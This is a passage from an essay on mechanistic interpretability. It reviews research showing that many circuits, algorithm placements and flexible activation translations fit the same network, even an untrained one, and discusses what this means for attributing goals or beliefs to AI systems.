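Results from interpretability research, which tries to find out what computations a network performs, support the opposite conclusion. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "at least one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations, using two common strategies.

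One strategy starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself. This search found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. The next step was to assign logic gates to the units in each circuit, keeping only assignments consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. To test a match, the experimenter gives a variable the value it would have for a different input, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's. The researchers tested two of the 56 XOR algorithms they listed on this network. Both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 placements of their variables in the network.

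Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuits and their interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

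These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. An observer who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses could merge them, much as Rosas and colleagues merge exact copies of a process. But the two different algorithms that passed would still conflict, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

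Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fit, and the decline was significant up to four gates. New situations have a similar effect on rival goals, since fewer explanations fit when there is more behaviour to account for. It is unknown whether the problem shrinks enough in large language models.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses what may be the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation. It presents an algorithm that estimates this without first interpreting either network, and demonstrates it on toy models and pre-trained language models. Two networks could pass such a test even if nobody could tell which of many interpretations they share.

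### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

The results also depend on how freely an experimenter may translate activations into an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there are no limits on the translation, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

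1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. Some setting of each layer produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

They tested how easily a computer could learn such translations. In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to say whether the statements "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" had the same truth value. Linear translations matched the expected algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as if the relevant variables were present mainly in those earlier layers. Flexible translations matched it almost perfectly in every layer. Even on networks with random weights, the most flexible translation correctly predicted the results of over 80% of interventions.

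The second task used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduced two people and then had one give something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. A flexible translation matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. It also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

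The proof shows only that a translation exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the one it constructs as an extreme form of overfitting. One algorithm, which copied the first group of numbers into a variable, never got much above 50% with any translation they trained.

Counting the translation's length against it would help only in small experiments. If a translation takes 10,000 bits to state and saves 1 bit on each test, the savings equal its length after 10,000 tests, even on a random network. Comparing trained and untrained networks is more informative. In the largest language model, a complex translation worked almost perfectly throughout training, but simpler ones worked only later, and a linear one came close only at the end. This is some evidence that training made the variable easier to use, because a much simpler translation is enough afterwards.

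### From variables to goals

A system's goal can be unambiguous even when more than one mechanism could explain its behaviour. All 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network give the same output, and a goal that compresses a system's behaviour compresses it equally well whichever circuit produces it. Méloux and colleagues likewise say that having no unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

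Agreeing on variables narrows the dispute but does not guarantee a unique goal either. Suppose two observers share sixteen variables and consider only goals of raising or lowering one of them. Each goal takes 5 bits to state, so neither observer can make a preferred goal shorter by choosing a convenient language. But if profit and the owners' approval always rise and fall together, "raise profit" and "raise approval" are equally long and predict the same actions.

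The choice of mechanism does matter when a goal attribution relies on evidence from inside the system. For the agent that may be in environment X or Y, only a reading of its activations could favour a belief of 0.9 over a belief of 0, but a flexible enough translation of those activations might produce either number. The reading would be good evidence only if the experimenter had restricted the translation in advance and shown that the same method fails on an untrained network.
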